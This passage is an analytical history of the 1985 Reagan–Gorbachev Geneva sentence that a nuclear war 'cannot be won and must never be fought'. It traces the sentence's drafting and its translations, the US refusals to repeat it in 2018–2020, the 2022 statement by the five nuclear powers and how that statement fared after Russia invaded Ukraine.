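The draft would have made the sentence a foundation for the whole relationship, with the promise about superiority following from it. In the published text, the two sides agree on the sentence and make the promise separately. The Defense Intelligence Agency had warned on 4 November that Moscow would seek new "principles" for relations between the superpowers or for preventing nuclear war, like those it had obtained in the declarations of 1972 and 1973. The agency thought the real target was the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), Reagan's missile defence research programme. If the clause about legitimate security interests had survived, Gorbachev could have cited it against SDI whenever the programme came up. The Americans had an obvious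 motive to remove the clause, but no known document shows who did so or when in the talks.

#### What the companion clauses do

The clause about conventional war was important because an ordinary invasion might look safer if both sides were certain that nobody would ever fight a nuclear war. This risk mattered most to Western Europe, which relied on nuclear weapons to deter a large Soviet army. By opposing any war between the two countries, the statement avoided suggesting that a conventional war was more acceptable than a nuclear one.

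The clause about superiority was easy to accept, because each government thought it described its own policy and restrained the other's. Gorbachev had accused the United States of seeking superiority through SDI. Shultz's notes for Reagan suggested replying that the Soviet Union had been seeking nuclear superiority for years. Reagan's government had already stated in December 1984, after a meeting with British prime minister Margaret Thatcher, that the West aimed at balance, not superiority. Neither side could learn much about the other's plans from a promise both believed they were already keeping, but each could quote it when it thought the other had broken it.

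The Geneva statement commits both governments to enhancing strategic stability but doesn't define the term. *Negotiating Primacy* (2025), an article on arms control in these years, shows how far apart the two governments were despite their shared vocabulary. It describes the Soviet idea of strategic stability as designed to constrain Reagan's nuclear build-up.

### Three days of negotiation

Gorbachev arrived in Geneva wanting a text. In his first private talk with Reagan, on the morning of 19 November, he said that they had to "find a formula at this meeting" that would help to resolve the larger questions, and that they needed to tell the world something about ending the arms race. This account comes from the American notes in the Reagan Library's *Geneva Meeting Memoranda of Conversation* (2026), which record only what the American side heard. The notes are edited, and staff were passing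 them on for Reagan to read in October 1986.

Reagan had not yet authorised a negotiation. That evening Shultz let Rozanne Ridgway, his assistant secretary for Europe, meet the Soviet drafters to find out what they wanted. The next morning she told him, "There is not a single formulation of ours they can accept." She thought the Soviets were punishing the Americans for having held back for weeks.

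At the final plenary session that afternoon, according to the American record in the Margaret Thatcher Foundation's *Cold War* (1985), Gorbachev said his side had always been ready for a communiqué and had dropped the idea only when the Americans seemed uninterested. Reagan said he might be to blame for the confusion. He disliked prearranged texts, and early in his presidency he had been uncomfortable at an economic summit where one leader read out a "pre-cooked document" on behalf of the rest.

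Shultz then offered options ranging from separate statements, with each leader speaking at his own site, to a written compilation of everything the sides had agreed. Gorbachev wanted a substantial joint text or none. He thought a list of minor agreements would make no sense to people in either country. At dinner he said it would be better to have no document than an "anemic" one.

Reagan also read out a paragraph on the arms talks that he hoped the two leaders could issue jointly. It called for 50% cuts to equal ceilings on "specific comparable categories" of weapons, and for a "separate" interim agreement on intermediate-range missiles in Europe and elsewhere, as a step towards eliminating them completely. The published statement contains the principle of 50% cuts "appropriately applied" and "the idea of an interim INF agreement" (INF stands for intermediate-range nuclear forces). It omits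 the word "separate", the equal ceilings and the aim of elimination. Both new phrases leave room for the two governments to disagree later about what they had endorsed.

Reagan now gave Shultz permission to negotiate. As the day's meetings ended, Shultz deliberately got Gorbachev to confirm several points aloud in front of the Soviet delegation, including the 50% cuts, a possible interim agreement on missiles, further summits and a cultural exchange. The Soviet negotiators then knew what their leader had accepted, and they knew that the Americans knew it too.

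#### The quarrel over dinner

It did not hold for long. During dinner Ridgway phoned Shultz to say that the Soviet team had stopped cooperating and would not go ahead with the cultural agreement unless the Americans accepted Soviet terms on airline flights between the two countries. Shultz blamed Georgy Kornienko, the first deputy foreign minister.

Shultz writes in his memoir that he returned to the room and accused Kornienko of obstructing his own leader, and that "all other conversation ceased". He adds that the American interpreter heard Gorbachev tell Kornienko, "We don't go back on our agreements."

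The American notes, which two interpreters prepared, are milder. In them, Shultz reported that the work was "going backward" and Kornienko replied that Shultz was the one who had wanted to link the two agreements. The two then argued about commercial terms for Pan Am, the American airline. Gorbachev said he did not fully understand the differences but wanted everyone to resolve them. His remark about not going back on agreements does not appear in the notes.

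Memoirs tend to embellish a scene and official notes tend to understate it, so the truth may lie somewhere between the two accounts. In both, Gorbachev told his staff to finish the job, and the fight that nearly stopped the statement was about airline routes and cultural exchanges. Neither mentions any dispute over the sentence on nuclear war.

#### The night of 20 November

Ridgway and Aleksandr Bessmertnykh, a Soviet foreign ministry official, negotiated until about six in the morning. This session was the most important part of the drafting and the worst documented. The State Department Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* records that "no formal memorandum of conversation was found". Researchers can compare the text from before and after the session, but no surviving official American note explains why any clause was cut.

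The leaders appeared together at Geneva's international press centre at ten o'clock on 21 November. Shultz remarked to Kornienko that both sides had made concessions to reach agreement. "Yes, and we did all the giving," Kornienko replied. The table above partly supports him, since the Soviet side lost its clauses on missile defence and on legitimate security interests.

### What joint drafting added

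Reagan and Brezhnev had each already stated their views on nuclear war publicly, so publicity alone can't explain whatever Geneva added. One difference is that neither government could now dismiss the sentence as the other side's propaganda, because its own leader had agreed to it.

At the dinner, Gorbachev argued that a joint document would show that the meetings had led to "common judgments, common results and common motives", and that both governments could use it as a basis for speaking to their allies and legislatures. He was reluctant to let the two leaders comment on it, because one "unfortunate phrase" might detract from it. Reagan wanted to speak, and they settled on statements of no more than three minutes. According to the Gorbachev Foundation's *35 Years Ago Mikhail Gorbachev and Ronald Reagan Met in Geneva* (2020), the joint statement was distributed as an official document of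 the General Assembly at the request of both countries' ambassadors to the United Nations.

The drafting also made it harder for officials in each government to disown the statement later, because they had spent a night defending its wording. Shultz put Richard Perle, a Pentagon official and well-known sceptic of arms control, on the drafting team. Shultz recalled that those in Washington who had most fiercely attacked having a joint statement now wanted to help write it.

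Negotiating also gave each side information that a speech would not have given. When a government refuses a proposed phrase, it reveals what it is unwilling to be held to. The Soviet negotiators learned that Reagan's team would not restate the 1972 treaty on missile defence, even in a document full of general goodwill. The Americans learned that Gorbachev, after arguing against SDI for two days, would accept a statement that did not mention it. Readers of the published text could not see this. The leaders had imposed a news blackout for the two days of talks, and Shultz thought it worked because neither delegation wasted energy giving the press its own version.

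The sentence itself is a weaker example. Reagan had been saying it since 1982 and the Soviet side had proposed it, so probably nobody had to give anything up to include it. Aumann's objection applies almost exactly, because a government that privately hoped to win a nuclear war would have signed as readily as one that did not. Most of what the negotiators learned about each other came from the clauses around it.

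### The sentence in Russian and Chinese

The two governments issued the statement in English and Russian, and the sentence differs slightly between the two. In English, a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". In Russian, it must never be "unleashed" and there can be no winners in it. The claim about winning is the same in both versions, but a rule against unleashing a nuclear war is different from a rule against fighting one.

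Fighting a nuclear war means taking part in one, whoever began it, while the Russian verb, "unleash", means starting one and usually implies blame. A Soviet commander who planned to fire only in response to an attack could therefore accept the Russian rule without reservation. Under the English wording, he would have to explain why retaliating was not fighting, the difficulty Gittings raised about the 2022 text.

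The Russian rule was harder on NATO, whose plans allowed it to use nuclear weapons first if its armies were losing. It was closer to Brezhnev's 1982 pledge to the United Nations that the Soviet Union would not be the first to use nuclear weapons. The Defense Intelligence Agency had expected Moscow to seek a no-first-use agreement in Geneva. There is no evidence that the Soviet translators chose the verb for this reason, and it may simply have sounded natural. But as a result, officials in each country read a rule that suited their own doctrine slightly better than the other side's.

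The Chinese version that Beijing used in 2022 is closer to the English. It reads *he zhanzheng da bu ying, ye da bu de*, roughly "a nuclear war can't be fought and won, and can't be fought at all". *Da bu de* can mean either that fighting is forbidden or that it is too dangerous, so the Chinese distinguishes a rule from a warning less clearly than the English does.

In Lewis's terms, the publication made it common knowledge that the two governments had agreed on something, including the claim that nobody could win. The rule would have been common knowledge only if both staffs had read the two verbs the same way. Each side's copy also named its own leader first, Reagan in the White House text and Gorbachev in a press copy published as *Geneva Summit* (1985).

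### How each side presented it

Reagan briefed NATO leaders in Brussels on his way home from Geneva and spoke to Congress that evening. He called the summit a fresh start but acknowledged that the two sides remained far apart on several issues. According to the National Security Archive, he presented it at home as a success in which he had kept SDI and pressed Gorbachev on human rights. Gorbachev stressed the agreement against nuclear war and played down the quarrel over SDI. Each leader emphasized the part of the summit his own public would most readily credit to him.

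Press coverage divided along similar lines. The Los Angeles Times' *Reagan Scores Clear Victory as Soviets OK Acceleration of Arms Talks* highlighted that the statement never mentioned SDI, and argued that Gorbachev had gained "tangible evidence to take home" that he could deal with the Americans. The MacNeil/Lehrer NewsHour focused more on the serious differences that remained.

The Politburo, the Soviet party's ruling committee, endorsed the result. Soviet officials' private views are harder to judge. Anatoly Chernyaev, a senior party official who had helped to draft the Soviet positions, wrote in his diary on 24 November that the military balance had not changed at all, yet a turning point was noticeable. The National Security Archive summarises the entry as saying that the leaders had come to understand that nobody would start a nuclear war. Chernyaev had the story second-hand from a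 colleague, but he was not writing to please an audience.

Gorbachev was more guarded in a speech to a large party conference four days later. He described Reagan as "maneuvering", said that the main American positions had not changed, and praised the "sacred" work of the defence industry. Either he was less convinced than Chernyaev, or he expected his listeners to be.

Shultz recalled only "firm support" from the allies in Brussels. The allied worries that American officials had recorded before the summit were mostly about SDI. Kenneth Adelman, who ran the American arms control agency, noted in a paper that Britain and France feared for the value of their own nuclear forces. Allies were also concerned that the American commitment to defend them might seem weaker, and that conventional war might become more likely if the Soviet Union had missile defences. In 1984 Thatcher had secured a public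 line that the overall aim was to "enhance, and not to undermine, deterrence". The Geneva sentence does not mention deterrence. Its rule that nobody must ever fight a nuclear war was awkward for Thatcher because Britain's defence rested on threatening a nuclear reply, and British officials were reluctant to repeat the sentence decades later for the same reason.

#### Washington 1987 and Moscow 1988

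Reagan and Gorbachev repeated the sentence at their next two summits that ended with a joint statement. In December 1987 they called it their "solemn conviction" and said that it would go on guiding them. The United Nations also circulated the text. The Los Angeles Times' *Bilateral Post-Summit Statement* (1987) used the opening words as its headline for extracts from the much longer document. In Moscow in 1988, according to the abridged text on Alpha History, they "reaffirmed" the conviction and their determination to prevent any war between the two countries.

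The sentence stayed the same while the words introducing it grew warmer. In 1985 the two sides "agreed" on it, which governments can do without believing it. The 1988 Moscow statement called it a conviction, which is a claim about belief. Readers can't check that claim, but it became more plausible as Soviet and American behaviour changed, and by 1987 the leaders had signed a treaty. The two missions in Vienna jointly asked for the Moscow statement to be circulated in English and Russian. Its opening, reproduced in the IAEA's *Text of the Joint USSR-USA Statement Following the Summit Meeting in Moscow* (1988), refers back to Geneva and Washington. By then the sentence belonged to a series, and dropping it from a later statement would have attracted notice.

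### Did it lead to the missile treaty?

In the INF Treaty, signed at the Washington summit, the two countries gave up all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Writers often give the Geneva declaration part of the credit. For example, 19FortyFive's *Quote of the Day By Ronald Reagan* says the declaration "helped pave the way" for this treaty and for START, the later treaty on long-range weapons. The National Security Archive more cautiously says that Reagan and Gorbachev built trust at the Geneva summit and opened a dialogue that made both treaties possible.

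The idea behind the treaty predated the summit. In 1981, Reagan had offered to cancel new American missiles in Europe if the Soviet Union dismantled its own, a proposal known as the zero option. According to a White House account in the Reagan Library, the United States deployed its missiles because Moscow refused. From 1983, the Soviet Union therefore faced weapons it badly wanted removed, which gave it a reason to negotiate independent of any declaration.

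The main obstacle was SDI, because Moscow had refused to cut missiles unless Reagan gave it up. In a paper of 29 October 1985, Adelman had already reported that the Soviets were "no longer tying an INF agreement to SDI". If that was right, the Geneva clause on an interim agreement recorded a concession Moscow had made before the summit. Shultz nevertheless saw the clause as "the first sign that we might succeed in breaking INF out for special treatment".

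Gorbachev withdrew the concession at the Reykjavik summit in October 1986, when he again tied the missiles to limits on SDI. He separated them for good only in February 1987. Both governments remained publicly committed to the Geneva sentence throughout, so it cannot explain either reversal.

Other explanations fit the timing better. In the summer of 1985, Gorbachev had replaced Andrei Gromyko, the long-serving foreign minister, with Eduard Shevardnadze. An American intelligence assessment that September described the Soviet economy as very weak and expected Gorbachev to be willing to spend less on defence. The National Security Archive also argues that, by listening to each other, Gorbachev came to see that SDI was a personal conviction for Reagan, and Reagan came to see that Gorbachev really did fear weapons in space. They could have learned this without publishing anything.

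A more modest claim, that the sentence helped Gorbachev argue for arms cuts at home, is plausible. He had to persuade generals and party officials that the Soviet Union could be safe with fewer weapons. That is easier to argue if nobody can win a nuclear war and neither side is seeking superiority, and after Geneva he could point to an American president's agreement on both points. His emphasis on the sentence at home fits this account. Clear support would be a Soviet official citing the Geneva text in an internal argument over the missiles. Chernyaev's diary comes closest, but his entry describes a change of mood three days after the summit, well over a year before Gorbachev gave way on the missiles.

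## Repeating the sentence: the five nuclear powers in 2022

The Geneva sentence remained in use after the Soviet Union dissolved. Dunn and Potter (2020), in *Time to Renew the Reagan-Gorbachev Principle*, found versions of it in both START treaties and in a committee report from the 1995 conference on the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). American and Russian negotiators then left it out of their 2002 and 2010 arms treaties, apparently without dispute. In 2018 Russia asked the United States to repeat the sentence and got no answer, and newspapers reported the lack of a reply.

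### Why refusing reveals more than repeating

Declining to repeat the sentence when asked is harder to dismiss than the omissions of 2002 and 2010, which could pass as an oversight or a change of style. A simple calculation shows why.

Suppose a rival is 90% sure that a government accepts the Geneva sentence. If the government does accept it, it would repeat the words on request 98 times out of 100. If it secretly thinks it could win a nuclear war, it would still repeat them 80 times out of 100, because saying them costs so little. These numbers are invented, but Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability on new evidence, then gives the rival's confidence after the request:

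- If the government repeats the sentence, confidence rises from 90% to about 92% (0.882/0.962).
- If it refuses, confidence falls to about 47% (0.018/0.038).

Aumann objected that a signature proves little, because even an insincere government would sign. That also makes a missing signature alarming. *Nuclear war to prevent, arms race to avoid* (2022), a commentary from the Russian think tank PIR Center, quotes the consultant Andrey Baklitskiy, who called it a "banality" when the five powers say that nuclear war is bad. He thought people should start worrying when the five can't even say it.

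How far confidence falls depends on how often a sincere government would refuse. Suppose it would refuse 10% of the time, perhaps because it distrusts the government asking or doesn't want to give it a diplomatic success. A refusal then lowers the rival's confidence only to about 82%. So a government that refuses has good reason to offer an innocent explanation, and its rivals have to decide whether to believe it.

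Arms Control Wonk wrote in 2019 that "all good affirmations require repetition." Repeating the sentence is more useful than the two extra points suggest when the people in charge have changed. Few of the officials who negotiated in Geneva were still in office thirty years later, and a planner in Moscow could reasonably wonder whether a new American president shared Reagan's view.

The public also learns of a refusal only if someone reports it, and the government that proposed the sentence is usually happy to do so. It may even propose a sentence because it expects the other side to refuse.

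### The American refusals

In October 2018, Russia sent the United States a draft joint declaration that included the sentence, before a visit by John Bolton, Donald Trump's national security adviser. Trump announced the same month that the United States would leave the INF Treaty, which it accused Russia of violating. Six months later, the newspaper Kommersant reported that the United States had never replied to the draft, according to The Moscow Times' *U.S. Ignored Russia's Nuclear War Prevention Pact* (2019). The Kremlin's spokesman promptly complained that the Americans routinely ignored Russian proposals.

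China raised the idea among the five states that the NPT recognises as nuclear powers, which have held regular talks since 2009 in what diplomats call the P5 process. Dunn and Potter report that China, which chaired the process in the months before an NPT meeting in May 2019, proposed a joint affirmation but failed to get one. It then asked for the meeting's official summary to refer to the sentence, and nobody publicly backed the request. Switzerland was the only other country to endorse the principle in the formal sessions. Russia kept quiet, although it had asked Washington for the same words seven months earlier.

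The best-known refusal came in February 2020, when the five met in London. Bugos and Masterson (2022), in *NPT Nuclear-Weapon States Reject Nuclear War*, write that the United States "balked" at a Chinese proposal for a joint declaration, but give no reason. Christopher Ford, an assistant secretary of state, led the American delegation, and Fu Cong, head of arms control at the Chinese foreign ministry, led the Chinese one (Bugos 2020, *Nuclear Powers Discuss Arms Control*). At the time, Washington wanted China to join arms talks with Russia, which Fu called "neither fair nor reasonable". Agreeing to the declaration would have given Fu a success while he was refusing those talks, which may partly explain the American refusal.

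The closest thing to an official reason came from the American embassy in Moscow, in response to the Kommersant story. Its spokeswoman said that Washington supported arms control with partners "that honor their commitments responsibly". That justifies caution about treaties better than it justifies not repeating a sentence that isn't legally binding.

A critic of the Trump administration gave another reason in The Foreign Service Journal (2020), that the White House was "reportedly concerned" about sending the wrong message to Pyongyang, presumably because Kim Jong Un might take the sentence to mean that he could ignore American nuclear threats. The same writer claimed that no American official was allowed to repeat the sentence.

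Ford gave a fuller argument five years later, although he was discussing the 2022 statement, not explaining his own delegation's actions in London. In *Nuclear Doctrines and Prospects for P5 Dialogue*, Ford (2025) warned against reading the sentence too rigidly. Like Gittings, he saw that the rule conflicts with the threat behind deterrence, but he worried that adversaries might believe the rule. He wanted the United States to clarify that the sentence expressed an "earnest hope" and did not weaken its determination to deter attacks on itself and its allies.

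Dunn and Potter had already answered this argument in 2020. They wrote that nuclear deterrence has always depended on a threat that the country making it would not want to carry out, and that the sentence does not make that problem worse. Reagan and his advisers strongly believed in deterrence and agreed to the sentence anyway. Since 1985, adversaries had also known of the conflict between the sentence and the threat without concluding that American weapons were useless.

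How Moscow interpreted the refusal is harder to establish. Dunn and Potter cite Russian experts who warned that American reluctance had raised questions about American intentions, but the two could not tell how much of this unease was real. Russia also had an obvious interest in sounding alarmed. If Russian officials thought that Washington was being difficult because of the INF quarrel, their confidence would have fallen only slightly, as in the 82% case. If they thought that American planners now believed in limited nuclear war, it would have fallen much further.

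The requests continued in August 2020, when 47 signatories from 16 countries called on leaders of nuclear-armed states to reinforce the principle, according to NTI (2020), an American non-profit that works on nuclear risks. Later that month Fu again asked for the sentence, together with a pledge not to target any country and a treaty on no first use (Chinese Foreign Ministry, *Director-General of the Department of Arms Control of the Foreign Ministry Fu*, 2020). In December Anatoly Antonov, the Russian ambassador, told an audience at Brookings (2020) that the proposal "has not found support in Washington".

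### From two leaders to five

On 16 June 2021 Joe Biden and Vladimir Putin met in Geneva, the site of the 1985 Reagan–Gorbachev summit, and reaffirmed the sentence in a short joint statement on strategic stability. American forces and war plans had changed little since Biden took office in January, so the reversal indicated that the earlier refusal to reaffirm the sentence had been the position of one administration. Russian planners could not have been certain of that before. The reversal also meant that another administration could stop repeating the sentence.

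Putin and Xi Jinping repeated the sentence on 28 June, in a statement marking the twentieth anniversary of their countries' friendship treaty. The English version followed the Russian wording, with "unleashed" in place of "fought". Gittings noticed that the Chinese foreign ministry left the passage out of its summary.

Biden had now said the sentence with Putin, and Putin with Xi, but Biden and Xi had not said it together. Some analysts thought Biden and Xi were the more valuable pairing, according to the European Leadership Network's *What is the Reagan-Gorbachev Formula?*. Since both statements were public, each leader could see what the other two had endorsed. But the Americans and the Chinese had not negotiated wording with each other, and the two published sentences differed.

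Britain and France were now the only holdouts. Before June they had been two of several reluctant powers, and the United States had been the most reluctant. Dunn and Potter describe Britain as publicly in step with Washington but privately more willing. Campaigners drew attention to the two countries' silence in a joint appeal that June, a private letter to the French president, Emmanuel Macron, in December, and a video campaign in which the UN's disarmament chief took part. London and Paris were reportedly considering a longer version of the sentence with more caveats.

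The five met in Paris on 2 and 3 December and submitted a joint paper on reducing nuclear risks a few days later. They planned to release a leaders' statement for the NPT review conference, where the treaty's members assess progress about every five years. The organisers postponed the conference, due to open on 4 January 2022, because of the pandemic, but the leaders issued the statement on 3 January anyway.

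### Who started it?

Several parties claimed credit for the joint statement. On the day of its release, Russian foreign ministry spokeswoman Maria Zakharova said that Russia had initiated it and been the most active participant (TASS's *Joint statement of five nuclear powers' leaders initiated by Russia*). According to the PIR Center's commentary, which supports her claim, Russia suggested after the Geneva meeting with Biden that the other powers do the same, and deputy foreign minister Sergey Ryabkov said publicly that he hoped the five would adopt something similar.

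A day later, Fu Cong said in the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Director-General of the Department of Arms Control of the Foreign Ministry Fu* (2022) that China had nudged all the parties towards the sentence and pushed for the clause on targeting. Campaigners pointed to outside pressure. Adam Thomson, director of the European Leadership Network, thought that its members' efforts, particularly with French decision-makers in December, had "made a real impact". Marc Finaud of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, whom the PIR Center also quotes, said that the five had acted after demands from non-nuclear states and NGOs.

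These accounts can all be partly true, since they concern different steps. Russia asked Washington first, in 2018. China was apparently the first to propose the sentence to all five. Independent writers support China's account, whereas Zakharova's claim about the drafting rests on her word. The campaigners' influence is the hardest to judge. Knox (2022), in *UN Security Council Members Pledge to Avoid Nuclear War*, notes that even a brief statement from the five often takes months of diplomacy, so a letter to Macron in December probably arrived late in the process. It could still have helped persuade an undecided government. Neither Britain nor France has published an account of why it changed its mind.

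The non-nuclear states may have mattered most, although they did not draft the statement. A new treaty banning nuclear weapons had entered into force in January 2021, and 59 countries had ratified it by the time of the statement. The five had jointly denounced the ban in 2018. Gittings suspects that they wanted better propaganda to compete with it, and SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, lists placating their critics in the NPT as one motive. This would explain why five governments that were quarrelling about almost everything else agreed on the statement. Reagan and Gorbachev had spoken mainly to each other and to their own publics in 1985, whereas the five all wanted to satisfy a large outside audience as well.

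### Clause by clause

The White House's *P5 Statement on Preventing Nuclear War and Avoiding Arms Races* (2022) gives the full text, which is less than a page long. The right-hand column below is mostly inference from what the governments wanted at the time. Only China has described which clauses it asked for.

| What the leaders wrote | Who had something to gain |
|---|---|
| Avoiding war "between Nuclear-Weapon States" and reducing strategic risks are their foremost responsibilities | All five, but not countries without nuclear weapons |
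| The 1985 sentence | China and Russia, which had asked for it for years |
| Nuclear weapons "should serve defensive purposes, deter aggression, and prevent war" | Britain, France and the United States, which worried about weakening deterrence |
| "Preserving and complying with" arms control agreements matters | Russia could stress "preserving", the United States "complying" |
| They remain committed to negotiating disarmament under Article VI of the NPT | All five, in answering the non-nuclear states |
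| Each intends to strengthen its own measures against unauthorised or unintended use | All five, since each chooses its own measures |
| None of their nuclear weapons are targeted at each other or at any other state | China, which pushed for the clause |
| They intend to seek diplomatic ways to prevent an arms race | China and Russia, which wanted to discuss American missile defence |
| They will pursue dialogue that acknowledges "each other's security interests and concerns" | Russia, which was about to open talks on security guarantees |

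The clause about deterrence looks like the caveat that Britain and France reportedly wanted, although no published record shows who wrote it. Dunn and Potter had suggested rewording the sentence to win over the doubters, but admitted that their alternatives were less simple. The drafters did better by leaving the old sentence intact and putting the qualification directly after it. This let people quote the Reagan–Gorbachev words exactly while giving defenders of deterrence a line to cite.

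But the five powers did not define "aggression". Every nuclear power believes its own weapons deter aggression by others, so each could accept the clause as a description of its existing policy.

The targeting clause, by contrast, is a claim of fact that outsiders can't check. It also changes little militarily, because crews can retarget missiles quickly. The leaders presented it as a restatement of earlier pledges. Fu argued that hearing it from leaders would build trust and make nuclear conflict through miscalculation less likely. The clause could also reassure non-nuclear states, since it applies to "any other State".

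The closing words recall the clause on "legitimate security interests" that the Soviet side had failed to secure in 1985. The 2022 version calls only for acknowledgment of such interests, but it suited Moscow well. The PIR Center linked the passage on diplomacy to the talks Russia had scheduled for 10 to 13 January with the United States, NATO and the OSCE, a European security organisation.

In March 2020, a few weeks after the London meeting, the five powers' foreign ministers issued a shorter statement for the NPT's fiftieth anniversary. It did not contain the Geneva sentence. The ministers promised to pursue negotiations on nuclear disarmament but dropped the treaty's words about ending the nuclear arms race "at an early date". In 2022 the leaders quoted that obligation in full, which Gittings calls a stronger commitment, at least on paper.

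The 2022 statement, however, seems less substantial than the 1985 one. SIPRI notes that the Geneva text was full of practical commitments and that the five leaders offered none. Reagan and Gorbachev had promised not to seek military superiority, and the 2022 statement contains no similar promise.

#### One day of agreement

Britain and France had worried that the sentence would create pressure to change policy, and it did so within a day. At his briefing on 4 January, Fu called on the other powers to give up deterrence based on first use of nuclear weapons and to make firm commitments on mutual no first use (Shine's *China calls on Big 5 to make firm commitment on no-first-use*). SIPRI drew the same conclusion from the text because it saw a contradiction between renouncing nuclear war and reserving the right to start one. China was the only one of the five with a no-first-use policy, and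 Ford later said nobody believed it.

The five had spent several years preparing a shared glossary of nuclear terms under the P5 process, with China in the lead. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026) reproduces the joint statements in which they described the work. A glossary can settle what counts as a strategic weapon, but not whether "must never be fought" rules out firing first, because the five disagree about that policy. The Biden administration's review of nuclear policy, published in October 2022, did not adopt no first use.

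### After the invasion of Ukraine

Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, 52 days after the leaders issued their statement. Putin warned that anyone who interfered would face consequences unlike any in their history, and three days later he ordered Russia's deterrent forces onto a special alert.

Whether Putin had broken his word is debatable. The leaders had taken responsibility for avoiding war "between Nuclear-Weapon States", and Ukraine has no nuclear weapons. They had not promised to refrain from nuclear threats, and Moscow could describe its warnings as deterring NATO's aggression. The Western reply was that Russia was the aggressor, and that protecting an invasion with nuclear threats does not serve a defensive purpose.

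Russia and the three Western powers were soon quoting the same text at each other. On 1 August 2022, as the postponed NPT conference opened, the United States, Britain and France called on Russia to stop its nuclear rhetoric and to recommit "in words and deeds" to the principles of the January statement. The same day, Putin wrote to the conference that nuclear war could have no winners and that nobody should ever unleash one. The conference ended without an agreed document because Russia objected to passages about a Ukrainian nuclear power station that its troops had occupied.

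In September Putin said that he would use all available means to protect Russian territory and that he was not bluffing. In early November the Russian foreign ministry said "we fully reaffirm our commitment" to the January statement, according to The Jerusalem Post, and called avoiding a clash between nuclear powers its first priority. This was also a warning, because Western countries were arming Ukraine and an appeal to avoid a clash amounted to an appeal for them to stop. The reaffirmation therefore gave Western governments little evidence about whether Russia would use a nuclear weapon in Ukraine, where no other nuclear power was fighting.

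China's behaviour that month is better evidence that the words had some use. On 4 November Xi told the German chancellor, Olaf Scholz, that the world should oppose the use or threat of nuclear weapons. Ten days later he met Biden in Bali. According to the White House, the two repeated that a nuclear war should never be fought and could never be won, and opposed the use or threat of nuclear weapons in Ukraine. This was the shared affirmation that Biden and Xi had not made in 2021, although it came in an American account of the meeting and not a joint text.

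The G20, a group of large economies, met in Bali the same week, and its leaders declared that "the use or threat of use of nuclear weapons is inadmissible". Read literally, this goes further than the January statement because it covers threats. All five nuclear powers belong to the G20. In January they had approved of nuclear weapons that deter aggression, and in November they called threats to use those weapons inadmissible, although deterrence depends on such threats. Diplomats understood the G20 sentence as a message to Russia, but it named no country, and Russia could accept it too. The G20 repeated the line in New Delhi in 2023.

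Russia's later conduct shows how little the words constrained it:

- In February 2023 Putin suspended Russia's participation in New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range weapons, 13 months after promising to preserve and comply with such agreements.
- In March 2023 he and Xi reaffirmed the January statement in Moscow and said that nuclear powers should not station nuclear weapons abroad. Four days later he announced that Russia would station some in Belarus.
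- In November 2024 Russia published a new nuclear doctrine. Its earlier version had allowed a nuclear response to a conventional attack that threatened the state's existence. The new one requires only a critical threat to sovereignty or territorial integrity, and treats an attack by a non-nuclear state with a nuclear power's support as a joint attack.

The doctrine was aimed fairly clearly at Ukraine and its Western suppliers. Russia has never withdrawn from the January statement, and its officials see no contradiction between the statement and the doctrine, a position the deterrence clause makes possible.

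### Words without measures, or a standard

Critics had expected much of this. On the day of the statement Beatrice Fihn, who led the campaign for the ban treaty, accused the five of "doing exactly the opposite in reality" by spending billions on new weapons. Knox pointed to the roughly 100,000 Russian troops already at Ukraine's border and called the pledge "ominous rather than reassuring". The Arms Control Association's *If a Nuclear War Must Never Be Fought, Then What?* had made a similar complaint about the Biden–Putin version, arguing that if nobody could win a nuclear war, the two countries should stop building up their ability to fight one.

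Heather Williams, a nuclear policy scholar, predicted in the online magazine Inkstick that the sentence would not settle disputes over arms control or help the NPT conference succeed, and that it would probably have no significant impact. She also warned that cooperation among the five might be short-lived. The first two predictions held up well, and the conference failed within eight months. She placed more hope in the five's early work on reducing nuclear risks, and recommended practical measures such as bringing China into the existing network of crisis communication centres and agreeing on rules for avoiding incidents in space. Published accounts of the five's later meetings describe discussions but no agreement on any such measure.

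Few defenders claimed that the sentence would be enough. Moniz and Nunn called it a foundation and listed the steps that should follow, starting with stronger safeguards against mistaken launches and a successor to New START. Germany, one of the non-nuclear states the five had hoped to satisfy, repeated the sentence and asked for "concrete steps towards nuclear disarmament" in the same press release (German Federal Foreign Office's *The Federal Foreign Office on yesterday's statement by the five permanent members* (2022)). Gittings, himself a critic of the five, gave a better defence when he pointed out that any interviewer could now ask a defence minister or a NATO secretary-general how the sentence squared with their plans. On this view, the statement is useful as a standard by which people can judge a government's threats.

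The events of 2022 partly support this. The three Western powers judged Russia's threats against the January statement, and Xi publicly opposed nuclear threats while remaining Russia's closest major partner. But the statement probably explains little of this. Xi had his own reasons to oppose nuclear use in Europe, and without the statement he would probably have opposed it in other words. There is also no evidence that any Russian official advised against a threat because Putin had signed the sentence. Russia has not used a nuclear weapon in Ukraine, but the likely reasons include fear of the Western and Chinese response and doubt about the military benefit, neither of which depends on the statement.

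The standard also works poorly against a government that can invoke it too. Russia gave up nothing by reaffirming it in November 2022, and doing so let its diplomats present Western arms deliveries as the real danger. A rule against threats would have been harder to use this way, which is perhaps why the G20 wording attracted more attention that autumn than the Geneva sentence.

The five have kept talking, and in 2024 they met in Riyadh, Geneva and Dubai at working or expert level. In Dubai on 4 December, two weeks after Russia published its new doctrine, they discussed nuclear doctrines. China, then the chair, called the discussion "candid" and said the five had agreed it was timely. Britain took over the chair in September 2025 and told the 2026 NPT review conference that it had convened two meetings, the latest in December 2025, on doctrines, perceptions of risk and practical ways to reduce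 risk. New START expired in February 2026 without a successor, so the 2022 statement's clause on preserving arms control agreements no longer covers any treaty limiting American and Russian long-range weapons.

The five have also changed how they report on their meetings. They issued a joint statement after each of their first four conferences, between 2009 and 2013. Russia and China announced the 2024 meetings in their own press releases.

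## Two separate accounts of one meeting: Biden and Xi in 2024, Trump and Xi in 2026

Washington and Beijing also report most meetings between their presidents in separate press releases, called readouts, usually published within hours of each other.

Two governments bargain over the wording of a joint text, and either can strike out a phrase. When they publish separate readouts, each can include points the other never accepted and omit points the other did accept. Officials often settle some of the wording beforehand, but neither side needs the other's approval for the rest.

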